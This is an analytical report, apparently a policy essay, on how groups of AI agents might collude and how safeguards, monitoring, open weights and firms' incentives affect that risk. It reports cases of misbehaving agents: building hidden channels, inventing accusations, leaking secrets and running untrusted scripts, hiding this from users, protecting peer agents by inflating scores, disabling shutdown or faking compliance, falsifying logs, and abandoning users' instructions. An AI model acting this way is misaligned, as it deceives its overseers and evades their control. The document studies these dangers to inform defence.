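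Attackers can also create false reports. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a human and running for weeks. In one attack, the researchers manipulated an agent into posting that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented further evidence. One agent called it "a vibes-based witch hunt" and received more downvotes than upvotes.

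Fake accounts can defeat a defence that relies on counting independent reports. In another attack, the researchers used three accounts to contact agents about the same invented audit, and each account named the other two as people who could confirm it. Many agents handed over private information. Others refused, and one observed that "a chorus is not a credential". An operator that acts on the number of reports could make the same mistake and shut down an innocent agent.

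A genuine report may also name the wrong agent. When the researchers asked one agent to question another under a pretext, the first agent rewrote the request in its own words, so the second had no sign that anyone else was involved. Microsoft Research recommends that platforms keep clear records of which agents told what to whom. An investigator could use these records to trace a reported message to its source.

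At this scale, AI models would probably have to do some of the reading, and they can be poor judges of other agents. Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the July records, and found that these agents often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol.

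Idowu and colleagues propose dedicated overseer agents with no stake in the task, which would watch messages and outcomes for signs of collusion, slow down suspicious traffic and pass cases to a human. These overseers don't depend on a recruiter approaching an agent that has a safeguard. However, they work only on channels the operator knows about, whereas an agent with a reporting safeguard could also reveal a hidden channel.

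### Warning other agents

An agent can also report to its peers, who can act without waiting for a human. On Microsoft Research's platform, a few agents began to behave protectively although nobody had told them to. One often posted warnings about suspicious content. Another wrote a statement on privacy that became one of the most popular posts, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before.

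Microsoft Research says this behaviour limited how far attacks spread and calls the finding an early sign, but it does not report how many agents were protective or the attack rates before and after. By contrast, a self-spreading message that it tested reached all six agents in the group and circulated for more than twelve minutes, until the agents ran out of permitted actions. The platform therefore shows that a few agents can influence others' refusals, but not what share of protective agents a network would need.

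In Vaid's experiments, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when the honest quarter of each network posted warnings, and at 30% when those agents stayed silent. Two warnings worked better than one in a smaller test with one cheater in view, where 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

The timing of a warning mattered even more. When agents were warned about a cheat that the system had not yet judged, 20% of them cheated. When the shared record showed that the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A warning that arrives after a scheme has visibly succeeded may come too late, and the July attack spread fastest after an agent announced a success. Placement also mattered, since a warning in the team chat cut cheating sharply while a note in the record made almost no difference.

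Exposing a scheme without removing it can leave much of the danger in place. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw them still cheated. Agents can still learn what to try from rejected code. An operator that receives a report should probably hide the offending messages as well as mark them as forbidden, though Vaid has not tested whether this works better than marking them alone.

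### Agents that protect other agents

Some agents may withhold a report because of the consequences for the agent they report. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on tasks that could lead to another AI's shutdown. For instance, an agent might have to grade another agent's work, knowing that a low score would get that agent shut down. The models had no instruction to protect the other agent, only a record of past dealings with it.

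All eight models sometimes protected the other agent. They inflated its scores, disabled the shutdown process, pretended to comply only while someone was watching, or copied its parameters to another server. The rate reached 99% in the most extreme case, and models protected the other agent more often when it had been cooperative. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) notes that firms are starting to have some agents supervise others, and that these supervisors may not grade accurately if a bad review could get the other agent shut down.

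A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the direction of the effect in five of the models but not its size. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. In four models, the replication replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as the AI. They may be reluctant to harm anyone they have worked with, and the behaviour doesn't seem to be loyalty among AI systems.

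Neither study tested whether agents would report a recruiter, so neither gives a value for *d*. But if the same reluctance applies, the best time to get a report is at the first approach, because an agent would be less likely to expose a group after exchanging useful results with it. Developers could also respond to a report with a pause and a human check instead of a shutdown, so that agents would have less reason to withhold reports and a false accusation would do less damage.

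### Monitored channels or none

The DeepMind researchers argue against trying to prevent collusion by removing agents' legitimate communication channels, because doing so "only encourages them to establish unmonitored back-channels" (quoted in The Indian Express). They recommend giving agents attractive channels that humans can monitor, along with rules for settling disputes and penalties that increase with each offence. In their experiment, the library and messages that spread the cheat also let other agents discover it and organise against it.

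Several cases support the first part of the argument. The July agents built a message board although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Clark reports that in mid-June, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's posted about 18,000 messages on an obscure German wiki. They were supposed to have read-only access to the internet, but they used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions. Anderson adds that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

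These cases show that isolation can fail, but they don't show that an approved channel would have stopped the agents from building a hidden one. Agents that want to break a rule have a reason to avoid a board that humans read. The DeepMind experiment gave every agent approved channels, so it had no comparison group without them. OpenAI also suspects that training with approved channels taught its agents to seek out unauthorised ones.

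The reporting formula gives a separate reason to prefer open boards to private messages. A private invitation has at most one possible reporter, while at 10% adoption a post on a board with 1,000 readers has 100 safeguarded readers who could report it. If each safeguarded reader independently had a 5% chance of making an effective report, one post would have a 99.4% chance of exposing the group, compared with about 10% for twenty private invitations.

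A scheme also spreads fastest on a board with many readers, so this advantage depends on a quick response. A platform could hide a reported post until someone has checked it. Attackers could abuse this rule to silence honest agents, but the harm would be small if the check took only minutes.

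## Are open-weight models the weakest link?

Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model. A developer can train the model to refuse unassigned cooperation, but a user can train that refusal out, and the developer can't take the copy back. Someone will almost certainly run agents without a safeguard, however careful everyone else is. Whether this removes the protection for everyone depends on how people's efforts combine.

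### Weakest link, total effort and best shot

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described three ways separate efforts can produce something a whole community shares. Under the weakest-link rule, everyone gets only as much as the smallest contributor provides. Under the summation rule, all the efforts add up, and under the best-shot rule, only the largest one counts. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the same three cases to computer security and illustrated them with a city's defences. A wall may be only as good as its lowest point, its strength may depend on the builders' total work, or the city may have several walls, of which only the highest matters.

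Suppose four AI firms spend 9, 8, 7 and 0 hours a week on protection. What they get for it depends on the job:

| What the firms do | Rule | Useful hours now | Useful hours if the idle firm puts in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard a password that all their agents know | Weakest link | 0 | 5 |
| Search message logs for invitations | Total effort | 24 | 29 |
| Try to decode a hidden message and share the answer | Best shot | 9 | 9 |

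Total effort comes closest to describing how a network breaks up, but none of these fits exactly. If agents have five random contacts each, 2,000 out of 10,000 can lack a safeguard before a large group forms, so the outcome doesn't depend on the least careful owner. A single perfect safeguard changes almost nothing, so it doesn't depend on the most careful owner either. The benefit of each extra adopter also varies. In a network of a million agents, the largest unsafeguarded group has about 93,000 members at 75% adoption, but at 85% it probably has a few hundred at most. Further adoption has little effect because the remaining groups are already small.

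The weakest-link rule does apply to some parts of the problem, such as harm that needs only two cooperating agents. It also applies when agents can choose between message boards, because a single board without rules can connect everyone who uses it. Varian showed that weakest-link systems become less reliable as more people take part. For example, if each owner of an open-weight model has a 1% chance of removing its safeguard, the chance that at least one does so is 63% with 100 owners and almost 100% with 1,000.

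Hirshleifer found that people neglect weakest-link goods less than other shared goods, because anyone who neglects them weakens their own protection too. This is somewhat reassuring where owners want protection, but it doesn't help against an owner who removes a safeguard to make agents collude.

### Safeguards that an owner can remove

The developer of a closed model usually runs it on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. If the developer learns that a certain kind of message draws agents into schemes, it can retrain the model, add a filter or close an account. With an open-weight model, people can download the model and run their own copies. The developer can publish a safer version, but the old copies keep working, and, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out, no lab can enforce a safeguard on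 those copies.

Researchers already use altered models in ordinary work. Wu and colleagues used an altered Qwen model, which refused less than the original, to write the unsafe histories in their experiment.

Some open-weight models refuse few harmful requests even before anyone alters them. The Next Web reports that in an evaluation by SaferAI, a non-profit, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or in biology with possible military or criminal uses. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, well over half the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so they have an interest in the comparison. Both tests used harmful requests of the kind a human might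 make, so they are weaker evidence of how models would respond to invitations from other agents.

### A secret in exchange for help

AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, more directly tested how agents respond to invitations from other agents. According to TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts*, it asked coding agents to repair a faulty pricing service and to keep a token (a kind of password) secret. They could get the solution from a forum with 24 other agents, but only after handing over the token and running a setup script from a source they had no reason to trust.

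| What the agent did | Forum with the group of agents, 181 trials | Ordinary forum |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up the token | 15% | 2% |
| Ran the script | 24% | 0% |

Two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3, accounted for much of what leaked. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, a closed model, refused every request in 50 trials, but a model with a true failure rate of 6% would do the same about one time in twenty.

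The result supports the worry about open weights, but not because safeguards can be removed. These models leaked with their original safeguards in place, so better training before release might have prevented much of it. TechRadar also notes that the leakiest models were cheaper than GPT-6.1-Sol, and the test can't separate the effects of price, ability and openness. Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* lists nine models, including Kimi K3, which is also open-weight but isn't one of the two it singles out for leaks.

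When the researchers told agents that failure would mean replacement by another agent, 34% ran the script, compared with 19% of those under no threat. An owner who puts such a threat in a prompt to get better work may therefore weaken a safeguard without changing the model.

Fewer than one in five of the agents that gave up the token told their users without prompting. When asked directly, all of them admitted it, as did 93% of the agents that had run the script. A routine question at the end of each task could therefore catch many such cases, whatever model the agent runs. But it would come too late to keep the token secret, and it works only if agents stay honest after joining something they want to hide.

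The 15% figure is a poor input for the threshold formula because it is an average over models that behaved very differently. With five contacts per agent, it would give an R0 of 0.75, too low for a scheme to spread, but a network of the models that gave up the token most often would have a higher R0. The test also didn't measure whether agents that gave up the token then recruited others.

### How far open-weight models lag

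If open-weight models were much weaker than closed ones, a collective of them might matter less. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

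The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the strongest existing models could be larger.

In cybersecurity the gap is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3 performed as well as closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the gap at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The two studies used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has grown since. It may still grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s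 AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate of up to nine months, because Chinese developers have less access to advanced chips and American firms have made it harder to use their models' answers as training data.

If open-weight models lag the best closed models by six to seven months, they would match the hacking ability of July 2026's best closed models in January or February 2027. They might take somewhat longer to match the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released. In the meantime, closed-model developers can study how collectives form and design safeguards against them. The Decoder reports that AISI warned that a shorter gap leaves defenders less time to prepare.

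The lag is weak evidence about whether agents would organise. Leaving a note in a shared folder takes little skill, and in Wu and colleagues' tests DeepSeek-v4-flash continued another agent's unsafe work 85% of the time. A willing but weaker model can also draw on a stronger model's abilities, as in the experiment by Jones and others on vulnerable code. The lag therefore limits what a collective of open-weight agents could do alone more than it reduces the chance that one forms.

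### How many unsafeguarded agents are too many

Suppose that every agent on a closed model carries a safeguard. The share of agents without one is then the share that run open-weight models, multiplied by the fraction of those that lack the safeguard. If 30% of agents run open-weight models and half of these have no safeguard, 15% of all agents are unsafeguarded. The threshold formula gives the largest share that a randomly connected network can tolerate:

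| R0 | If the other agents' safeguards are perfect | If they prevent 90% of joinings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 44% |
| 2.5 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 20% | 11% |

A share of 15% is tolerable in every cell except the bottom right one. If none of the open-weight agents had a safeguard, the share would be 30%, which is tolerable at an R0 of 2 or 2.5 but too high at 5.

The share of agents that run open-weight models is uncertain but may well grow. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will gain ground in repetitive automated work, where cost matters a lot.

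The share of agents that lack a safeguard may be easier to influence than the share that run on open-weight models. Most people who run a coding or customer-service agent don't want it to join a scheme, and few would bother to remove a safeguard that came with the model and didn't get in the way. They would have a reason to remove it if, like the safety instructions in Peigné and colleagues' chemistry experiment, it made agents refuse many harmless requests. Interconnects has described the adoption of open models as "brutally concentrated". If a few developers account for most open-weight agents, their default settings matter more than any owner's ability to change them.

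### Scattered, clustered or on a platform

The tolerable shares assume that unsafeguarded agents are scattered at random. Take 10,000 agents with five contacts each, of which 1,500 run open-weight models without a safeguard, and suppose the other 8,500 have perfect safeguards. The outcome depends on where the 1,500 are:

| Where the 1,500 agents have their contacts | Unsafeguarded agents reached at each step | Largest group |
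|---|---|---|
| Scattered among all agents | 0.75 | Two or three dozen |
| Half with one another | 2.5 | About 1,340 |
| Half with one another, through platforms that block 90% of invitations | 0.25 | A handful |
| All on one board without rules | Almost all at once | 1,500 |

Agents that use open-weight models may cluster. A startup that chooses a cheap open-weight model will probably use it for all its agents, and those agents will work together. But agents that handle orders or book travel interact mostly with other companies' systems, which tends to mix models.

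A platform's filter works regardless of which models its users' agents run, which is why the third row differs so much from the second. The figure assumes one attempt per contact. If an agent can send each contact ten differently worded invitations, and the filter's errors are independent, the number of agents reached at each step rises to about 1.6 and a large group can form again. The platform would need to limit repeated invitations as well as filter them.

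### What hosts can add

Many customers never handle the weights of the open models they use. They pay a hosting company to run the model, and that company can check messages going in and out just as the developer of a closed model can. Safeguards therefore depend on who runs the model as well as on who trained it:

| Safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model on a host | Open-weight model on the owner's machine |
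|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal trained into the model | Developer can update it | Host chooses the version | Owner can remove it |
| Filter on messages in and out | Developer | Host | Only if the owner wants one |
| Rules on a message board | Board operator | Board operator | Board operator |

AE Studio's test incidentally gave an example of the middle row. Head Topics reports that the providers' content filters cut short the trials of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The experiment was legitimate, but the filters would presumably have interrupted a real exchange of that kind too.

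Hosting rules are much better at stopping collectives that nobody intended than ones an owner is helping to form. A careless owner is unlikely to leave a host because it filters invitations to collude, but an owner who wants a collective can move to a host without the filter or buy computers.

Models that can run at home are less capable than the best ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best AI systems within a year. Anyone who wants the strongest open-weight model sooner needs expensive hardware or a host, so hosts have some influence over the most capable agents, though it fades as smaller models catch up.

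### Open weights in defence

Restricting open-weight models would also deprive defenders of a useful tool. Hugging Face used one to investigate the July attack on its own systems. An investigator has to show a model stolen credentials and attack code, which a closed model may refuse to handle. Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini, in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up*, cite such refusals as one reason their security company, Hacktron, tests open-weight models. They worry less about outright refusals than about a closed model quietly getting worse at security work after an update, because they can't tell why it got worse. Fasano and colleagues criticize GLM-5.3 but acknowledge that its abilities help defenders.

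Open weights may be useful against collectives in particular. A firm that follows Anderson's advice to monitor agents with a different model can run an open-weight monitor on its own machines, without sending private message logs to a competitor. The firm also decides when to change the monitor, so a test of how well the monitor recognises recruitment stays valid until then. But attackers can download the same monitor and practise evading it.

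Closed weights let a developer enforce a safeguard, but the developer can also choose not to. The July collective formed among agents running on closed models, after OpenAI itself had switched off many of the usual protections.

### When open weights defeat partial adoption

Open-weight models are the weakest link when a few agents are enough to do the harm. If two copies without safeguards can carry out an attack, it doesn't matter whether 80% or 99% of other agents would refuse to help. Protection then has to come from limiting what any two agents can access, such as payment systems or private data.

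The danger of a large collective is greatest when one owner runs many unsafeguarded agents on private machines and lets them share files. No host or platform stands between those agents, and other people's safeguards can't cut their connections. Those safeguards can still stop the group from growing beyond the owner's fleet. Its size then depends on the owner's computing power, which may range from a laptop to a data centre.

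Such an owner can also lower the adoption share by adding unsafeguarded agents. In the example with 1,500 unsafeguarded agents among 10,000, the scattered agents form only fragments because they are 15% of the total. If someone started about 625 more and they mixed freely with the rest, the unsafeguarded share would pass 20% and a large group could begin to form, even if every existing adopter kept the safeguard. An adoption target for a network that includes open-weight models therefore needs a margin for growth in the number of unsafeguarded agents.

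Open-weight models are much less of a threat to partial adoption when they have many unconnected owners who keep the default settings, and when their agents meet others mainly through hosts and platforms with rules. An open-weight agent that tries to recruit others there will mostly approach agents that decline. If 85% of agents carry a safeguard that also reports invitations, and half of the approaches to them lead to an effective report, an agent that approaches five others at random has about a 6% chance of avoiding an effective report. It could improve those odds by approaching only models known to accept such invitations.

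## What if one large firm does not adopt?

Suppose 10 million agents are running and 95% of them carry a perfect safeguard. If the other 500,000 belong to many different owners and have five random contacts each, the largest group they form has about a dozen members. If one firm runs all 500,000 and lets them share a file store, they form a single group of 500,000, even though the adoption rate is the same.

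Even without a common store, the firm's agents can form a large group if enough of their contacts are inside the firm, as in the earlier examples of clustering. The largest group has about 290,000 members if 30% of their contacts are inside the firm, and about 446,000 if half are. Everyone else has already adopted, so any further adoption must come from the firm. To break up the group when half of the contacts are inside the firm, it would have to safeguard 60% of its agents or close the channels between agents that work on separate tasks.

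Dividing the same 500,000 agents among smaller firms may not help much. Say 5,000 firms run 100 agents each, every firm has its own file store, and every agent has one contact outside its firm. Each firm's group then has 100 outside contacts, and about five of them are unsafeguarded agents at other firms. Five such links per group are enough to join nearly all the groups into one. The groups would stay apart only if firms had fewer than about 20 agents each, or if their agents seldom dealt with outsiders.

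### What groups of different sizes have done

High adoption can still leave many agents without a safeguard. In a population of 10 million, 99.99% adoption leaves 1,000 agents without one, more than the about 700 that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Much smaller groups can do things that single agents can't. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave teams of identical agents a shared folder and 25 puzzle games whose rules they had to work out by playing. Teams of three solved as many games as 13 agents working alone, and teams of five matched 33 agents working alone. Single agents failed one game in all 64 attempts, but teams of five solved it 65% of the time. The gains came from only a few games, since most of the 25 were too hard for the model whether the agents worked alone or in teams.

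Teams did worse than separate agents when they had little computing power, and no better on a set of tasks without a reliable measure of progress. Breaking into a computer system often provides such a measure, because a password or an exploit either works or doesn't. A small team might therefore gain a lot on this kind of task.

Coordination doesn't always make agents more efficient. In Anthropic's search for software flaws, described earlier, the group was no more efficient than separate agents in the code that both searched. The two approaches had only 12 flaws in common, so the group mainly looked in different places. The choice of model also made a large difference. A group running Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws, compared with 266 for a group running Mythos Preview. Anthropic expects coordination to beat separate searching in future.

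Other Anthropic experiments show how agents in large groups can obstruct each other's work. When groups of 10 to 80 agents built a computer game, the share of code changes that made it into the game fell as the groups grew, steeply for the two oldest models. Some newer models avoided conflict by rarely editing one another's files, but all the games were bad. In another test, agents competing for a limited computing service sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

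OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the largest successful group, about 10,000 agents that proved the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. The proof took 88 hours and 2.7 million messages, and it settled a question that had been open for about 90 years. Nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem, on fluids without friction, in about 50 hours.

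The main problem probably didn't require 10,000 agents. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Noam Brown, who works on groups of agents at OpenAI, thinks 1,000 might have done nearly as well. He gave the model itself more than 90% of the credit. In tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, most of the improvement came from increasing the number of agents from one to 10. A group of 100 was well ahead after two hours, but groups of 10 or 30 caught up with more time.

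| Agents | What they did | Who set the aim |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Usually solved a game that no single agent had solved | Researchers |
| 45 | Found 266 software flaws | Researchers |
| Nearly 100 | Solved the problem on fluids without friction | Researchers |
| About 700 | Attacked Hugging Face | The agents |
| About 10,000 | Solved the Navier–Stokes problem | Researchers |

Adding agents mainly makes a group faster, with diminishing returns. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, estimates that the useful work done by a group running one OpenAI model grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, a group with ten times as many agents works only about four times as fast. But speed matters if a group has to finish before anyone notices it, so a firm's half a million agents could still be more dangerous than a thousand.

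### Why nobody knows a safe size

A group's size may also determine whether it can sustain itself. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models agents that break into computers and use them to run more agents. In each round, some agents join the group and others drop out because their budget runs out or somebody shuts them down. If agents work alone, additions and losses both rise in proportion to the group's size, so size doesn't affect whether the group grows. If they work together, larger groups succeed more often, so additions exceed losses above a critical size.

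For example, suppose a successful attempt adds half as many agents as the group has, and 5% of agents drop out in each round. The group then grows if more than 10% of its attempts succeed. Suppose also that a group of 100 fails 95% of the time, and that each tenfold increase in size cuts the failure rate by a tenth. A group of 1,000 then fails 85.5% of the time. The critical size is about 330, so a group of 100 dies out and a group of 1,000 keeps growing.

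If a better model raised the success rate of 100 agents from 5% to 8%, the critical size would fall to about 160. A group size that was safe with last year's model might therefore be unsafe with this year's. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that tests on small groups can't guarantee the safety of larger ones. They propose enlarging groups step by step in controlled conditions while measuring how their hacking ability grows.

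The paper presents its model as a toy theory, and it doesn't give a safe size for any real system. The model assumes that a group never runs short of computers to break into and that large groups are no easier to detect than small ones. If detection rises with size, which seems likely because a larger group creates more chances for someone to report it, growth could stop before a group becomes very large.

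Access matters as much as size or capability. Half a million agents that can edit only their own scratch files could do little harm. The July group had a capable model, a shared service that it could turn into a route to the internet, and leaked passwords. If any one of these had been missing, its 700 agents would probably have achieved much less.

### Why a firm might decline

A firm that separates its agents gives up some of the gains from teamwork, and developers increasingly train models to work in groups. *Avalon-M1* (2026) trained agents with a reward for the whole group's result, and their average score on 16 tests rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The agents also began to reason more about one another and offer more help. These habits would help someone recruiting agents into a collective, although the study didn't test whether the agents also helped those outside their group.

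Better cooperation between agents can work against users as well as for them. Anthropic gave three agents the same piece of software and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language. The agents began to sabotage one another. Those running older models often either locked the others out or never settled the conflict. Agents running Mythos 5 agreed on a truce in 98% of runs. In several of those runs, they held a contest between the three versions, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions.

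*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) uses the term "multi-agent security tax" for the cooperation and performance that a system loses when its operator tightens control over how agents coordinate. Safety instructions reduced cooperation more in Peigné and colleagues' chemistry experiment than safeguards did in Hagag and colleagues' tests of newer models. A firm that expects its rivals to avoid this loss by not adopting safeguards has another reason not to adopt them itself.

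How much a firm gives up by adopting a safeguard depends on what the safeguard forbids. OpenAI divided its mathematical agents into groups, let them communicate only within their group, and used another AI system to carry useful ideas between groups. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated the agents throughout. A firm could similarly keep approved teams and cut only the links between unrelated tasks. It would give up far less this way than by making every agent work alone. But an approved team of 10,000 agents is still a large connected group, and keeping it on its assigned aim depends on monitoring.

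### How one firm's choice affects another's

Firms that share a risk can each have a good reason not to act first. The standard example in *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) is an airline deciding whether to screen luggage for bombs. Screening protects the airline from its own passengers' bags but not from bags that arrive from an airline that doesn't screen.

For an AI firm, screening corresponds to separating and monitoring its own agents, and the transferred bag corresponds to a collective that forms at another firm and then breaks into the first firm's systems. In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, an unprotected firm has a 20% chance of causing itself a loss of 1,000 and a 10% chance of passing such a loss to the other firm. Protection costs 185. The table shows each firm's expected cost, including protection.

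| | Firm B protects itself | Firm B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A protects itself** | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| **Firm A doesn't** | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If B adopts, A pays 185 if it also adopts and 200 if it declines, so A should adopt. If B declines, A pays 285 if it adopts and 280 if it also declines, so A should decline. (The cost when neither adopts is 280 rather than 300 because the model assumes that a second loss does no further damage.) Both firms adopting and both declining are therefore stable outcomes, and the firms can get stuck declining even though each would save 95 if both adopted.

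One firm's refusal to adopt can remove another's incentive to do so. Suppose safeguards would reduce A's performance so much that its total cost of adopting is 250. A then declines whatever B does. Without A's adoption, protection is worth only 180 to B, less than the 185 it costs, so B declines too. A fine of just over 70 would make A adopt whatever B does, and B would follow without being fined. Making A pay for losses it passes on would also work, since protection would then be worth up to 300 to A. But liability requires tracing a loss to its source, and Kunreuther and Heal point out that investigators took many months to trace the bag that destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988.

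The effect is weaker when losses are rare. If both probabilities are 1%, protection is worth 10 when the other firm adopts and 9.9 when it doesn't, so the other firm's refusal would hardly change anyone's decision. It matters more with many firms, especially if a loss that starts at one can spread to all. Here are the results for ten firms with the original numbers, assuming either that a loss can spread to only one other firm, like a bomb in a bag, or that it can spread to all of them, like a computer virus:

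| | Spreads to one other firm | Can spread to all |
|---|---|---|
| Value of protection if no other firm adopts | 181 | 77 |
| Value if one other firm declines | 198 | 180 |
| Other firms that must adopt before a cost of 185 is worth paying | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

In the left-hand case, three adopters are enough to tip the other seven into adopting, and a single holdout doesn't weaken the incentive. In the right-hand case, one holdout gives all the others a reason to drop the safeguards. A collective that steals one company's data is closer to the left-hand case, and one that plants malicious code in widely used software is closer to the right-hand case. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) calls the smallest group that can tip the rest the minimum critical coalition, and shows that no other way of tipping them is cheaper.

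Some safeguards give firms the opposite incentive. Kunreuther and Heal note that a person surrounded by vaccinated people has little to gain from a vaccine. Similarly, a safeguard that mainly blocks invitations from other firms' agents becomes less useful as those firms adopt it, so the last firm may rely on the others instead of adopting. Separating a firm's own agents stays useful because the danger starts inside the firm. Even then, the firm may decline if the damage falls on others, as most of it did in July.

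### What firms and governments had in place by late 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced the most detailed changes. It said it was building more isolated environments for agents' code and had cut more high-risk work off from the internet. It now requires automated monitoring of models' written reasoning during all training with tools and all tests of its stronger models. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

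OpenAI tested its current monitoring on the July records and found that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the company had already improved the monitor using lessons from the same incident. It also acknowledged "significant cost and delays" to its research, and said that some work still needed upgrades before it could resume. OpenAI had strong reasons to accept this after a serious incident, but a competitor that has not had one may be less willing to.

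None of this is verified practice. Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' behaviour in July, but their remit excluded OpenAI's planned remedies, and they didn't check the company's account. They found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records they evaluated, though only on a small scale. Outside inspectors would therefore need access to logs that the agents can't alter. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents.

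Industry guidance is voluntary and mostly concerns other dangers. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, appeared a month before the July attack. It recommends isolated environments, the narrowest permissions a task allows, monitoring and audit logs, all of which could hinder a collective. But it focuses mainly on attackers who hijack agents, and it warns that tighter limits can make agents less useful. It also expresses doubt that people can review every output when agents work in parallel and influence one another.

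Several laws cover the risks of advanced AI more generally. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt purely internal use, so they would not cover tests like OpenAI's.

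None of these three laws expressly requires a firm to keep its agents apart or to monitor the messages between them. A regulator could, however, interpret the Californian and European laws as requiring developers to manage the risk from unmonitored groups of agents. Australia has commissioned a framework rather than a rule. The framework, by Reid and colleagues, sets out who could act on each risk but makes no policy recommendations.

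| Measure | What it asks of firms | Binding | What outsiders can tell so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's changes | Separate and monitor its own agents | By company policy | Mainly OpenAI's own account |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | Isolate agents, limit permissions, keep logs | No | Which practices it recommends, not who follows them |
| Californian and EU laws | Manage serious risks and report incidents | Yes | What developers disclose |
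| Reid and colleagues' framework | Match controls to who governs the agents | No | Not a record of adoption |

### Could an agreement among a few firms be enough?

The concentration that makes one holdout dangerous also makes an agreement easier to reach. If a few firms run most of the strongest agents, a regulator has only those firms to inspect. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation that governs every agent in a system can impose controls on all of them at once, but not when its agents mix with others on the open internet. The ten-firm example also shows that a few adopters can sometimes lead the rest to adopt.

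Computing costs limit the number of such firms. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), OpenAI put the cost of solving the Navier–Stokes problem in the "millions of dollars". Few organisations could run 10,000 of the strongest agents for days, and even fewer could run 500,000. An agreement among those that can would cover fragments of a collective contained within a single firm, which adoption by other firms can't affect.

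The agreement would not cover every group large enough to do harm. If the mathematical run cost $5 million, that is about $500 per agent, so 700 similar agents would cost about $350,000. Thousands of companies could afford that, and open-weight models may make it cheaper. The agreement would work best against very large groups and groups that need the most capable unreleased models, and least well against a small team with access to something valuable.

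Kunreuther and Heal suggest that a trade association could refuse to do business with firms that don't adopt a safeguard. AI firms could likewise refuse connections from a holdout's agents. This would limit how far those agents could recruit beyond their own fleet, and the holdout might lose customers. The holdout's agents would still have their private file store. Breaking up that group would require a rule that applies inside the firm and an inspector who can check compliance there.
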